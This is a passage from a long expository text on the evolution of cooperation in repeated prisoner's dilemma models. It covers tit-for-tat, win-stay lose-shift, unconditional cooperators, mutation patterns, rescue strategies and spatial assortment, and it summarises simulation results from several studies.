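For very large populations, the 2007 article finds that when ALLD and TFT are the only strategies, TFT prevails almost all the time whenever b exceeds c. When ALLC is added, ALLD prevails almost all the time instead. As the population grows, the chance that one TFT player takes over from defectors shrinks exponentially, while the chances that ALLC displaces TFT and that ALLD displaces ALLC never fall below some fixed positive level. Unconditional cooperators harm nobody directly in this model, but the possibility of playing ALLC is enough for defectors to replace reciprocators.

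### A reciprocator that exploits unconditional cooperators

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) avoids this outcome. Its players repeat their last move if it earned them T or R and switch if it earned P or S. When one of two cooperating WSLS players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, so the mistake lowers their payoffs only slightly.

WSLS players, unlike TFT players, exploit ALLC players. A WSLS player who defects by accident against an ALLC partner receives T, counts that as a win and keeps defecting until another error interrupts it. In the running example, the WSLS player averages 2.5 a round and the ALLC player 0.5. ALLC therefore cannot drift into a WSLS population and open the way for defectors to invade. Danielson's simulations included cooperators who exploit other cooperators, and WSLS is a simple example of such a strategy.

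WSLS has its own weakness, because it cooperates with an unconditional defector every other round. In a population of half WSLS players and half defectors, WSLS earns more only if b is more than three times c. Imhof and colleagues found the same condition for WSLS to win against ALLC and ALLD when selection is weak. When TFT is also available, b need only exceed 2c, because TFT breaks up the population of defectors and WSLS then replaces TFT. Imhof and colleagues therefore call TFT a catalyst for cooperation.

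Their calculations for 10,000 players, with c equal to 1, gave these shares of time:

| b | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05% | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.10% | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 3.4% | 0.06% | 96.5% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

ALLC never holds the population for more than a thousandth of the time, whether defectors or cooperators are winning. Adding generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after a defection with some fixed probability, does not help ALLC. When that probability is one tenth and b is 1.5, generous tit-for-tat holds the population 63 percent of the time and ALLC 0.01 percent. So a quite forgiving strategy can do well in this model, as long as its forgiveness is limited.

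A larger set of strategies weakens the dominance of any one of them. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* also simulates all sixteen deterministic strategies that respond to both players' last moves. With a low cost of cooperation, WSLS was the most common strategy, accounting for 26.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for ALLD. With a high cost, ALLD was the most common, at 26.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for WSLS.

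### Indirect invasion

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen examined whether a cleverer reciprocator could end the cycle. They assumed that players make no errors and placed no limit on which strategies may appear.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, including TFT when the probability of another round, w, is high enough. None of them is robust against indirect invasions, in which a neutral mutant makes it possible for a third strategy to invade. García and van Veelen illustrate this with a population of TFT players, where ALLC is the neutral mutant and ALLD then invades.

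ALLC can always drift into a population of reciprocators that never defect first. Reciprocators could prevent this only by testing their partners with an occasional unprovoked defection, as Prober-Retaliator did in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation. But then a different neutral mutant would be able to drift in.

The same reasoning applies to populations of defectors, so the cycle never stops when everyone defects. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns what they earn and can spread by random drift. In the running example, once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 10 percent of the population, a TFT mutant earns more than the residents. The mutant loses 1 to each defector but gains about 9 in total against each suspicious partner, with whom it takes turns helping.

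Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can enter in the same way, but only if suspicious players make up a larger share of the population. An ALLC player totals 17 against a suspicious partner, who cooperates from the second round onwards, and −10 against a defector. It earns more than the residents when suspicious players exceed 10/27 of the population, about 37 percent. Unconditional cooperators can therefore enter a population in which no one has yet cooperated, if enough of its members would return help.

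García and van Veelen built algorithms that follow a simulated population from one common strategy to the next and check whether each is an equilibrium. The simulations agreed with the theory. Earlier, in 1987, Axelrod had let strategies with a memory of three rounds evolve in populations of 20, and cooperation sometimes collapsed and recovered in runs of only 50 to 150 generations. Kristian Lindgren later found similar cycles in runs of up to 90,000 generations. García and van Veelen conclude that players' cognitive ability may matter little to the cycling, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutation explores the possible strategies.

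Their theorem requires exact ties. Errors break many of these ties, which is why the population can consist of WSLS players nearly all the time in the 2007 calculations. Which description better fits a real population depends on whether its members make mistakes often enough for the resulting differences to affect selection.

### The pattern of mutation

All these finite-population calculations assume that a mutant is equally likely to play any of the available strategies. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examined what happens without that assumption. With two strategies A and B and rare mutation, the ratio of their long-run shares is

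s(A)/s(B) = [μ(B→A) × ρ(A)] / [μ(A→B) × ρ(B)],

where μ is the rate at which one strategy mutates into the other and ρ(A) is the probability that a lone A player takes over a population of B players. A sufficiently lopsided pair of mutation rates can therefore reverse any disadvantage in the game, as long as selection has finite strength.

How lopsided the mutation rates must be depends heavily on the strength of selection. Suppose the running example has 20 players and only ALLC and ALLD are present. At the strength of selection used above, defectors' offspring would have to turn into unconditional cooperators about 3.6 billion times as often as the reverse for ALLC to hold the population half the time. If selection were a hundred times weaker, 1.25 times as often would be enough. Biased mutation can therefore offset a small disadvantage of unconditional cooperators, but is unlikely to offset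 a large one.

García and Traulsen then considered the eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. Three letters describe each strategy: the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. ALLC is CCC, TFT is CCD and ALLD is DDD. In one version a mutant could play any of the eight, while in the other a mutation could change only one letter, as a small genetic change or a slight adjustment of habit might.

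With unrestricted mutation, TFT was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of conditions, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. One-letter mutation sharply narrowed that range, and the population spent much less time in full cooperation.

The likely reason is that TFT is one letter away from ALLC but two from ALLD, so defectors can no longer produce a TFT player directly. They have to go through a strategy such as suspicious tit-for-tat (DCD), which spreads among them only by drift. In the running example with 20 players, this intermediate step succeeds with probability 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the direct jump to TFT. ALLC is three letters away from ALLD, but this gives it little protection. The strategy CDC, which cooperates first and then does the opposite of its partner's last move, is one letter away from ALLC and scores 29 against ALLC players, who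 score 20 against each other. Every further step from CDC to ALLD is also advantageous.

Other mutation patterns help near-unconditional cooperators. When García and Traulsen swapped two strategies' places in the mutation layout, the most common strategy under strong selection became one that defects once and then always cooperates. It outperformed every strategy that could arise from it by a single mutation. García and Traulsen use the swap to show that arbitrary mutation patterns can produce almost anything, and treat the one-letter version as more natural.

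The rate of mutation also matters, not only its pattern. The models in this section assume that mutation is very rare, so a TFT mutant among defectors has to succeed alone. If mutation were frequent, several TFT players would often be present at once, and in a large population that could be enough for them to do better than the defectors. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) argues for a benefit of this kind. In the infinite population that Toupo and colleagues studied, where mutants are always present, the pattern of mutation made less difference.

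### Cooperation without perfect altruists

*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a simulation study by the physicist Alexandre Morozov of Rutgers University and Alexander Feigel of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was published in May 2026 and attracted headlines about cooperators beating cheats. In the model, a player's willingness to cooperate can vary with the opponent, for example with the opponent's appearance or pattern of behaviour. The model assumes no kinship, spatial structure or explicit rule of reciprocity, but the mechanism requires players to meet repeatedly and recognise one another consistently.

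Populations in their simulations often reached high levels of cooperation and kept them when new selfish mutants appeared, but this outcome was not certain. BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* reproduces a plot of two populations over 2,000 generations, in which one reaches almost complete cooperation and the other collapses into selfishness. In the successful population, cooperation remained contested for a while and then rose abruptly.

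In the Rutgers account, Morozov presented the result as overturning the lesson that cheats always take over in the long run. That lesson holds for the one-shot game between players who treat everyone alike. Repeated games had produced cooperative populations long before 2026, and a player who recognises opponents over many encounters already has most of what a reciprocator needs. Morozov and Feigel's model is new in that it gives players the ability to discriminate between opponents and lets selection determine how they use it, rather than building in a reciprocal strategy.

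The study supports ALLC less than the headlines might suggest. Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All* describes players who each cooperate with some individuals and cheat others. In Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Morozov says that "nature doesn't need perfect altruists for cooperation to evolve". A community can be highly cooperative on average even if no member helps everybody.

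Such a community's resistance to selfish mutants does not show whether an unconditional cooperator could survive in it. That would depend on how the others responded to a player that never retaliates. If they tended to cooperate with it, it would do about as well as they did, and its frequency could drift as it does among TFT players. If some of them learned to exploit it, as WSLS players in effect do, it would keep cooperating and earn the lowest payoff in a cooperative population.

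## Unconditional cooperators who turn to tit-for-tat only under attack

Unconditional cooperators need reciprocators only while defectors are around. At other times, tit-for-tat players lower the average payoff because they retaliate against each other after errors. In *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025) asked whether a population could produce reciprocators when defectors arrive and lose them afterwards. In their model, everyone starts as an unconditional cooperator (ALLC). When an unconditional defector (ALLD) appears, some of the cooperators' offspring adopt a rescue strategy, X. If the rescue works, the defectors die out, X dies out after them, and everyone plays ALLC again.

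### A single defector without a rescue

The finite version of the model has 100 players in a Moran process. They play an infinitely long donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and occasionally make errors. Payoffs affect reproduction as strongly as in the previous section's finite-population example.

One ALLC player switches to ALLD. The defector's usual advantage per round, c + b/(N − 1), is 1.05 here. The probability that defectors take over is

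ρ = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−k(c + b/(N − 1))) for k from 1 to N − 1).

Each term of the sum is 0.35 times the one before, because e^(−1.05) is 0.35. The sum is about 0.54, so ρ, the probability that a single defector's descendants take over, is 1/1.54, or 0.65. In the other 35 percent of cases the defectors die out by luck, usually while there are only one or two. Once there are five, their chance of dying out is about half a percent. A population of unconditional cooperators would on average lose to the first or second defector that appeared.

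### Which rescue strategy works best

In the basic version, while any defector is alive, each offspring of an ALLC player adopts X with probability μ. Offspring of ALLD and X players always inherit the parent's strategy. No individual changes its own behaviour, so the ALLC players keep helping defectors throughout the invasion. The process ends when everyone plays the same strategy, and Pal and colleagues calculated the probability of this outcome for each of the three.

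For X, they tried all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, which respond to both players' last moves. The table shows the average payoff per round for five of them, calculated from the payoff formulas in the article.

| Strategy X | X earns from ALLC | ALLC earns from X | X earns from ALLD | ALLD earns from X | X earns from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Firm-but-fair | 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
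| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cooperate only after exploiting the partner | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | 5 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

TFT restored the ALLC population most often. It gives defectors nothing, so each ALLC player that TFT replaces lowers a defector's payoff by 5 a round. In a large population with these payoffs, ALLC players out-earn defectors once TFT makes up more than 20 percent of the population (c/b), and TFT players out-earn defectors once they are more than half as numerous as ALLC players. TFT never exploits ALLC, and it does worse than ALLC once the defectors have gone.

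Win-stay, lose-shift also stops many invasions, but ALLC does not recover afterwards. Win-stay, lose-shift exploits ALLC, so it earns more in any mixture of the two. The population then tends to become all win-stay, lose-shift, though it remains cooperative. Three other strategies also suppressed defectors but did not restore ALLC as reliably as TFT did.

Firm-but-fair was the only strategy with results comparable to TFT's. It behaves like TFT except that it cooperates after both players have defected. This ends feuds sooner, so firm-but-fair players earn 3 from each other instead of 2 and are harder for ALLC to displace. But firm-but-fair helps a defector every other round.

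Four choices of X made a takeover by defectors more likely than no rescue at all: ALLD, anti-tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates except after mutual cooperation, and one that cooperates except after exploiting its partner. The last three help a defector in every round, as ALLC does, and also exploit ALLC players, so the unconditional cooperators face two kinds of exploiter instead of one.

Pal and colleagues also searched beyond deterministic strategies, using a population of 50. Among reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move, the best rescuers were close to TFT, and at some mutation rates the best was exactly TFT. Among all memory-one strategies, the best rescuer always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after mutual defection, so it cooperated fully with ALLC and defected fully against ALLD.

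### Why tit-for-tat's weakness helps

In this model, the population's return to ALLC depends on the feuds that errors cause between TFT players, although errors are usually a problem for reciprocity. Without errors, only neutral drift would decide between ALLC and TFT once the defectors had died out, and a population left with 50 players of each would return to ALLC half the time. With errors, ALLC has an advantage that grows with the number of TFT players left.

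That advantage is large enough that, in a population of 100, a single ALLC player among 99 TFT players would take over with probability 0.86, and five would almost certainly take over. With firm-but-fair in place of TFT, the probability for a single ALLC player would be 0.63.

The payoff TFT players get from each other also depends on the kind of error they make. Pal and colleagues show that two TFT players earn (b − c)β/(α + β) each, where α and β are the relative frequencies of accidental defection and accidental cooperation. The article's calculations assume that the two errors are equally frequent. If accidental cooperation were the only error, TFT players would earn the full b − c from each other and ALLC would have no advantage over them.

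A high payoff against its own kind therefore helps the rescuer defeat the defectors but makes it harder for ALLC to displace it later. Pal and colleagues calculated the payoff that best balances these effects for an X that cooperates fully with ALLC and defects fully against ALLD. This payoff is high when μ is small, because there are few rescuers and they need a high payoff to succeed. It falls as μ rises, then begins to rise again at high mutation rates, perhaps because the defectors must be removed before all the ALLC players have disappeared.

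### How strong and how fast a response

Intermediate mutation rates worked best for both TFT and firm-but-fair. If μ is too low, too few rescuers appear in time. If it is too high, defectors rarely win, but the population may end up all TFT. Pal and colleagues attribute this to TFT far outnumbering ALLC by the time the defectors die out. When TFT is the rescuer, a few surviving ALLC players can easily take over, so the main danger is that none are left. When μ is 1, every birth to an ALLC parent produces a TFT player, so ALLC cannot replace its losses until the last defector is dead.

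One remedy is to let X players' offspring turn back into ALLC once the defectors are gone. The population then always returns to ALLC unless defectors win, so it no longer matters whether ALLC can out-compete X. With this change, the strategy that cooperates only after exploiting its partner did slightly better than TFT, as long as μ was not too high. It probably does better at the start of an invasion because it earns 4.5 from each ALLC player, close to a defector's 5, while TFT earns 4.

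Pal and colleagues also tested a delayed response, in which no rescuers appear until 25 of the 100 players are defectors. About 35 percent of invasions fail before reaching that point, and the rest would be practically certain to succeed without a rescue. The delay made every rescuer less effective, and for most strategies the result was almost the same as with no rescue, even for some that had done fairly well with an immediate response. Only TFT still brought the probability of restoring ALLC close to 1.

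TFT can start late because in an infinitely long game it earns 0 against defectors, the same as they earn against each other, and 2 against other TFT players. As defectors replace ALLC players, their own payoffs fall, so fewer TFT players are needed to out-earn them. When Pal and colleagues made the response grow in proportion to the number of defectors, TFT was again the best rescuer and did about as well as with a fixed μ of 0.5.

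### The infinite population

The second version of the model describes a very large population of ALLC, TFT and ALLD players, in shares x, y and z. ALLC players turn into TFT players at a constant rate μ, and f stands for each strategy's payoff and φ for the average:

- rate of change of x = x(f_ALLC − φ) − μx
- rate of change of y = y(f_TFT − φ) + μx
- rate of change of z = z(f_ALLD − φ)

The payoffs are f_ALLC = b(x + y) − c, f_TFT = (b − c)(x + y/2) and f_ALLD = bx. This version has no danger signal, so ALLC players produce TFT players all the time, whether or not there are any defectors. It therefore models a permanent defence rather than a response to attack.

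Suppose first that there are no defectors. Mutation adds TFT players while selection removes them, because they feud. The two balance when TFT's share is √(2μ/(b − c)). A few defectors then fail to spread if TFT's share is at least (c + μ)/b. These two conditions meet at the first critical rate,

μ₁ = b(1 − √(1 + c²/(b − c)²)) + c²/(b − c).

For b = 5 and c = 1 this is about 0.096. At the second critical rate, μ₂ = (b − c)/2, ALLC players turn into TFT players so fast that eventually none are left. The table shows where the population settles for different values of μ.

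| μ | ALLC | TFT | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cycles around 40% | cycles around 20% | cycles around 40% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| 0.096 (μ₁) | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 (μ₂) or more | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without mutation, the three shares circle indefinitely around the values in the first row, but any small amount of mutation makes them settle. As μ rises towards μ₁, the defectors' share shrinks and ALLC's grows. Beyond μ₁ the defectors are gone, and further mutation only replaces ALLC players with TFT players. ALLC's share therefore peaks at μ₁, the lowest rate that keeps defectors out. Pal and colleagues prove that at this rate or above, defectors die out from any starting mixture that includes some players of another strategy.

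The coexistence is stable in the strict sense, and the unconditional cooperators are the majority. Guarding against defectors lowers the average payoff at the peak only slightly, from 4 to about 3.9. But TFT players never disappear, and the unconditional cooperators could not keep their share without them.

The peak is much lower when c is large relative to b. With b = 5 and c = 3, μ₁ rises to about 0.49 and ALLC peaks at 30 percent. With the payoffs of the running example (b = 3, c = 1), the peak is 62 percent. Pal and colleagues also analysed a version in which mutation happens only at birth. In that version, with b = 5 and c = 1, ALLC again peaks at 78 percent, when about 2 percent of its offspring become TFT players.

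### Helpers that later disappear

Pal and colleagues call the reciprocators in their finite model "temporary helpers". They are needed only during an invasion, whereas in most theories of reciprocity the population ends up consisting of conditional cooperators. Earlier models without direct reciprocity also had similar helpers.

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation*, simulated players on a grid who either contribute to a shared pot or free-ride. Some cooperators give up a little of their payoff to watch their neighbourhood, and move away when fewer than half their neighbours cooperate. In some conditions these mobile cooperators escape exploitation and help weaken the defectors. Once the defectors are gone, ordinary cooperators displace the mobile ones because they keep their full payoff. Lee and colleagues call this the Moor effect, after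 the line "The Moor has done his duty, the Moor may go".

Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, simulated cooperators, defectors and players who pay to punish defectors. When fines and punishment costs were both high, punishers and defectors earned little where they met, and cooperators who did not punish spread along the border between them. These cooperators replaced the punishers there, which let the defectors advance. Once the punishers were gone, the defectors eliminated the cooperators too.

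The same thing could happen in the rescue model, because ALLC starts to out-earn TFT before the defectors are gone. With b = 5 and c = 1, it does so once there are more than half as many TFT players as defectors. Continued mutation prevents this by producing new TFT players as long as any defector remains. Szolnoki and colleagues' model has no such supply of punishers.

In two other models, other strategies protect unconditional cooperators. In *Suppressing defection by increasing temptation* (2024), some cooperators are "smart" at an extra cost. When this cost is low, they keep defection to a minimum and unconditional cooperators benefit most, but when it is too high, defectors dominate almost everywhere. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies a "protective" strategy that treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. An exploiter loses the help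 of every protector, so it benefits only if there are enough unconditional cooperators per protector. This strategy requires players to know how an opponent would treat others.

### What the rescue depends on

Both stages of the rescue depend on the length of the game. In a shorter game, TFT players lose something to each defector in the first round. They also have less time to retaliate against each other after errors, which weakens the advantage that lets ALLC displace them. In games averaging ten rounds, with b = 5, c = 1 and errors in 1 percent of moves, a TFT player among other TFT players earns about 3.66 a round, and an ALLC player among TFT players earns about 3.92. The difference is 0.26, compared with 2 in the infinitely long game.

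The model also assumes that reciprocating has no complexity cost. If TFT players had a small one, as in the model by Toupo and colleagues, a population of defectors would resist the first few TFT players. In Pal and colleagues' infinite population, by contrast, TFT can always invade ALLD.

The payoffs also matter. With Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma payoffs, Pal and colleagues found that TFT was still the best strategy for restoring ALLC. They then tried a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is best for both players but a lone cooperator does badly. Two cooperators earned 5 each, two defectors earned 4 each, a lone defector earned 4.9, and a lone cooperator lost 20. TFT barely improved ALLC's chances and sometimes made them worse, and no other deterministic strategy reliably restored ALLC.

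The reason is probably that feuds lower TFT players' payoffs. Two TFT players who make errors average about −1.5 a round in this game, while two defectors earn 4. GRIM, which cooperates only after both players have cooperated, stopped the defectors at high mutation rates, but the population was then more likely to end up all GRIM than all ALLC. Letting GRIM players' offspring turn back into ALLC might prevent that.

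The model also assumes that a single mutation can turn an unconditional cooperator into a suitable reciprocator. That holds under the one-letter mutations that García and Traulsen studied, but it may not hold for real organisms. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found that reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations in which the researchers introduced about one reciprocating robot per generation, but that it never arose spontaneously. If unconditional cooperators cannot easily produce reciprocators, the danger signal cannot trigger a useful response.

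The mutation rule is also unusual. García and Traulsen considered only mutation rates that stay fixed over time and do not depend on which strategies are common. In the finite rescue model, mutation begins when defectors appear and stops when they die out. In a human population, some people might learn to retaliate when they see cheating. In a biological population, parents would need to detect defectors and produce a different kind of offspring in response.

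Evolution might also remove the rule, which Pal and colleagues fix in advance. If some ALLC players inherited a tendency to ignore the danger signal, all their offspring would play ALLC, while some offspring of other ALLC players would play TFT. Once there were enough TFT players to hold back the defectors, the ALLC offspring would earn more than the TFT offspring. Players who ignored the signal would therefore be second-order free riders and could spread over repeated invasions, until too few players who respond to the signal were left to stop the next one.

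Even if the rule persists, the finite model covers only one invasion at a time. A population that recovered from 99 percent of invasions would still lose to defectors after about 100 invasions on average, and it could not come back because defectors never mutate in this model. ALLC survives here by recovering from invasions rather than resisting them, and only if some of its offspring retaliate.

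## Unconditional cooperators who interact only with neighbours

In the models so far, players meet partners at random, and unconditional cooperators last only while reciprocators hold defectors back. If cooperators instead meet mostly one another, most of their help goes to other cooperators, so they can out-earn defectors even though nobody retaliates.

### How much assortment unconditional cooperators need

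Assortment, written r, is the degree to which players meet their own type more often than chance would give. In the simplest model, a player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is ALLC's share, the payoffs per round are:

- ALLC: r(b − c) + (1 − r)(xb − c)
- ALLD: (1 − r)xb

ALLC players earn rb − c more per round than defectors, so they do better whenever r > c/b, which is one third in the running example. The length of the game does not matter, because repetition multiplies both payoffs by the same number. The share x drops out too, so above the threshold ALLC grows from any starting share and defectors cannot invade it, while below the threshold ALLC dies out. At r = 0.5, a lone defector among ALLC players totals 15, compared with 30 at r = 0, while the ALLC players total 20. ALLC then survives in the strictest sense without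 help from TFT.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the same condition for help between relatives, with r as their degree of relatedness. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, retell the story that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane would give his life for more than two drowning siblings or more than eight cousins. Siblings share half their genes and cousins an eighth, so with b = 3 and c = 1 selection favours unconditional help between siblings but not between cousins. According to *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015), cooperation is also evolutionarily stable in finite populations when relatedness is high enough, and defection is stable when it is low enough.

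Assortment can have causes other than kinship. Players may create it by leaving defectors, or it may arise because offspring settle near their parents and form clusters of the same strategy. Neighbours in a cluster also compete with each other for space, which affects whether cooperation is favoured.

### Clusters on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated cooperators and defectors on a square grid. Two cooperators score 1 each, a defector scores T (between 1 and 2) against a cooperator, and all other scores are 0. Each player plays one round with each of its eight neighbours and one with itself. Then all players simultaneously switch to the strategy of the highest scorer in their own neighbourhood. Players have no memory, so they cannot retaliate.

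A cooperator deep inside a cluster scores 9. On a straight edge, a cooperator scores 6, and the defector facing it touches three cooperators and scores 3T. Since T is below 2, the defector scores less and the cluster grows. But a defector at the corner of a small block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5T, which is more than 9 when T is above 1.8. When T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators therefore spread along straight edges and defectors spread from corners. The pattern never settles, but cooperators make up about 32 percent of the grid from almost any starting arrangement. On EvoLudo, a website of game simulations, symmetrical starting positions produce shifting patterns called evolutionary kaleidoscopes.

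These results depend on players always copying the best neighbour. Hauert and Szabó used a noisier rule on a grid where each player has four neighbours. A randomly chosen player compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and usually adopts the strategy that earned more. Cooperators then survived only if c/(b − c) was below about 0.021, so b had to be more than 48 times c. In the running example, c/(b − c) is 0.5. Just below the threshold, cooperators form small clusters that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish.

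Hauert and Szabó also rewired the grid so that each player had four random partners from anywhere in the population. Cooperators did significantly better, although Hauert and Szabó had expected the loss of local neighbourhoods to hurt them. A common mathematical shortcut, which tracks only pairs of neighbours, put the threshold at 0.29 instead of 0.021 and gave the same result for both networks.

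### The rule b/c > k

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) studies networks in which every player has k neighbours. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with chances proportional to their fitness. If the population is large and payoffs affect fitness only slightly, selection favours cooperators when b/c > k.

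When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site, each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because offspring settle next to their parents, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector does. It therefore receives b more, but it loses kc by helping all its neighbours. The cooperator has the higher payoff if b > kc, which is the condition r > c/b with r = 1/k. In the running example b/c is 3, so ALLC is favoured on a ring, where each player has two neighbours, but not on a grid where each has four.

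"Favoured" here means only that, when mutation is rare, the population consists of ALLC more than half the time. Because payoffs barely affect fitness, the share of time may be only slightly above half.

The rule is also exact only for very large populations. With N players, the condition becomes b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k). If 50 players have ten neighbours each, b must exceed 16c rather than 10c. If each player's neighbours make up at least half the population, selection never favours cooperation.

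The update rule matters even more. Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. A cooperator now competes with an adjacent defector, which it also helps. That help cancels the advantage of the cooperator's one extra helpful neighbour, so the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that birth-death updating never favours cooperation, however the cooperators are arranged at the start. If players instead imitate their neighbours but may also keep their own strategy, *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* reports that cooperation is favoured when b/c > k + 2.

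The table adds two more rules, which *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares with the first two. The results are for weak selection.

| First step | Second step | Can neighbourhoods favour ALLC? |
|---|---|---|
| A random player dies | Its neighbours compete to fill the site, by payoff | Yes |
| A random player reproduces | Its offspring replaces a neighbour, more often a low earner | Yes |
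| A player reproduces, by payoff | Its offspring replaces a random neighbour | No |
| A player dies, more often a low earner | A random neighbour fills the site | No |

Cooperation can therefore succeed when payoffs affect the second step, but it fails when they affect the first, regardless of whether birth or death comes first.

In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) found this sensitivity troubling because no natural population follows a strict order of one birth and then one death. They let each step be death-birth with some probability and birth-death otherwise. Only pure birth-death updating ruled cooperation out. With any share of death-birth steps, a large enough b/c favours cooperators, though the required ratio grows as those steps become rarer. The effect is therefore not an artefact of one rule,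 but the threshold depends on the share of death-birth steps, which is hard to measure.

The rule also assumes that mutation is rare, so that neighbours usually share a strategy inherited from a common ancestor. Frequent mutation puts defectors inside clusters of cooperators, and cooperators then have, on average, less than one more helpful neighbour than defectors do.

### Adding tit-for-tat to the grid

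Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, put ALLC, ALLD and TFT players on the same kind of grid, with four neighbours each and a noisy imitation rule like Hauert and Szabó's. TFT players pay a cost m for monitoring each partner, and the game is long enough to ignore their first-round loss. The table gives the payoff to the player named on the left, where T is again the temptation, between 1 and 2.

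| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ALLD | T | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 − m | −m | 1 − m |

The three strategies replace one another in a cycle: ALLC displaces TFT because it avoids the monitoring cost, ALLD displaces ALLC, and TFT displaces ALLD. On the grid, these replacements occur along moving fronts, while each strategy's overall share stays constant.

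Without tit-for-tat (TFT) players, unconditional cooperators survive alongside defectors only when the temptation to defect, T, is barely above 1, so they nearly always need TFT players somewhere on the grid, though not as permanent neighbours. With TFT, all three strategies coexist over the whole range of temptations if the monitoring cost m is low enough. At T = 1.99, m has to stay below 0.468. A higher temptation lets TFT survive higher monitoring costs, because it strengthens the defectors, whom TFT players replace as they spread.

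The outcome is less steady when players have random partners instead of adjacent ones. When the temptation is high, the whole population can swing from ALLC to ALLD to TFT and back to ALLC. At T = 1.6, the shares oscillate when the cost m is 0.01, hold steady at 0.08, oscillate again from 0.125 to 0.17, and hold steady at 0.25. At still higher costs, only defectors remain. In the largest swings, each strategy in turn takes over almost the whole population and the others nearly die out. Szolnoki and colleagues saw strategies die out by chance even with 25 million players, and prevented this by randomly changing the strategy of one player in 100,000 at each step. ALLC therefore survives these swings by repeatedly recovering from near extinction, with some help from mutation.

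Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, used a grid of 128 by 128 players to study how cooperation might have begun among the molecules that preceded life. Each player plays 2,000 rounds with each of its eight neighbours, with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, then copies the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. Players sometimes make the wrong move, some more often than others.

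The typical error rate decided which strategy won:

- With no errors, TFT took over most of the grid.
- With about one error in a million moves, TFT eliminated the defectors and ALLC then displaced TFT. A pair of TFT players makes a mistake in only about one game in 250, but that is enough when players always copy the best score.
- With errors in about 3 percent of moves, isolated islands of ALLC survived among defectors.
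- With errors in about half of all moves, defectors took over everything.

The islands are the clearest case of ALLC surviving on a grid without TFT beside it. If no one makes errors, a three-by-three block of ALLC players surrounded by defectors neither grows nor shrinks. The central player earns 24 a round from its eight neighbours, while the best-placed defector touches three ALLC players and earns 20. Everyone else in the block neighbours the central player, so they copy it and keep cooperating. The ALLC players who border defectors earn at most 15, so the defectors keep defecting. A two-by-two block disappears at once because none of its players has only cooperating neighbours. Under a noisy rule, in which players sometimes copy a worse neighbour, such islands would erode.

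The "mutation threshold" in the article's title refers to mutation in error rates, not in strategies. When neighbours who copy a player also inherit its error rate, and that rate can mutate, TFT players with few errors outscore those with many. Starting from a typical error rate of one in 10,000, TFT took over the entire grid once the probability of mutation passed about 1 percent, and held it until the probability reached about 80 percent. The cooperators that take over are therefore reciprocators, and ALLC is eliminated.

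### Combining repetition with assortment

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, simulated repeated games with an unlimited supply of possible strategies. With repetition alone, indirect invasions kept populations swinging between cooperation and defection, and defection was considerably more common. When they added a small amount of assortment, selection favoured high levels of cooperation by conditional strategies.

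In the running example, very little assortment is enough to let TFT in. A rare TFT player among defectors earns more than they do if

r > c(1 − w)/(b − cw),

which is 1/21, or about 5 percent. In a one-round game the condition becomes r > c/b, because TFT then behaves exactly like ALLC. Assortment also makes drift towards ALLC less dangerous. Defectors can invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC only if ALLC's share exceeds

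[(b − c)/((1 − r)b) − (1 − w)]/w.

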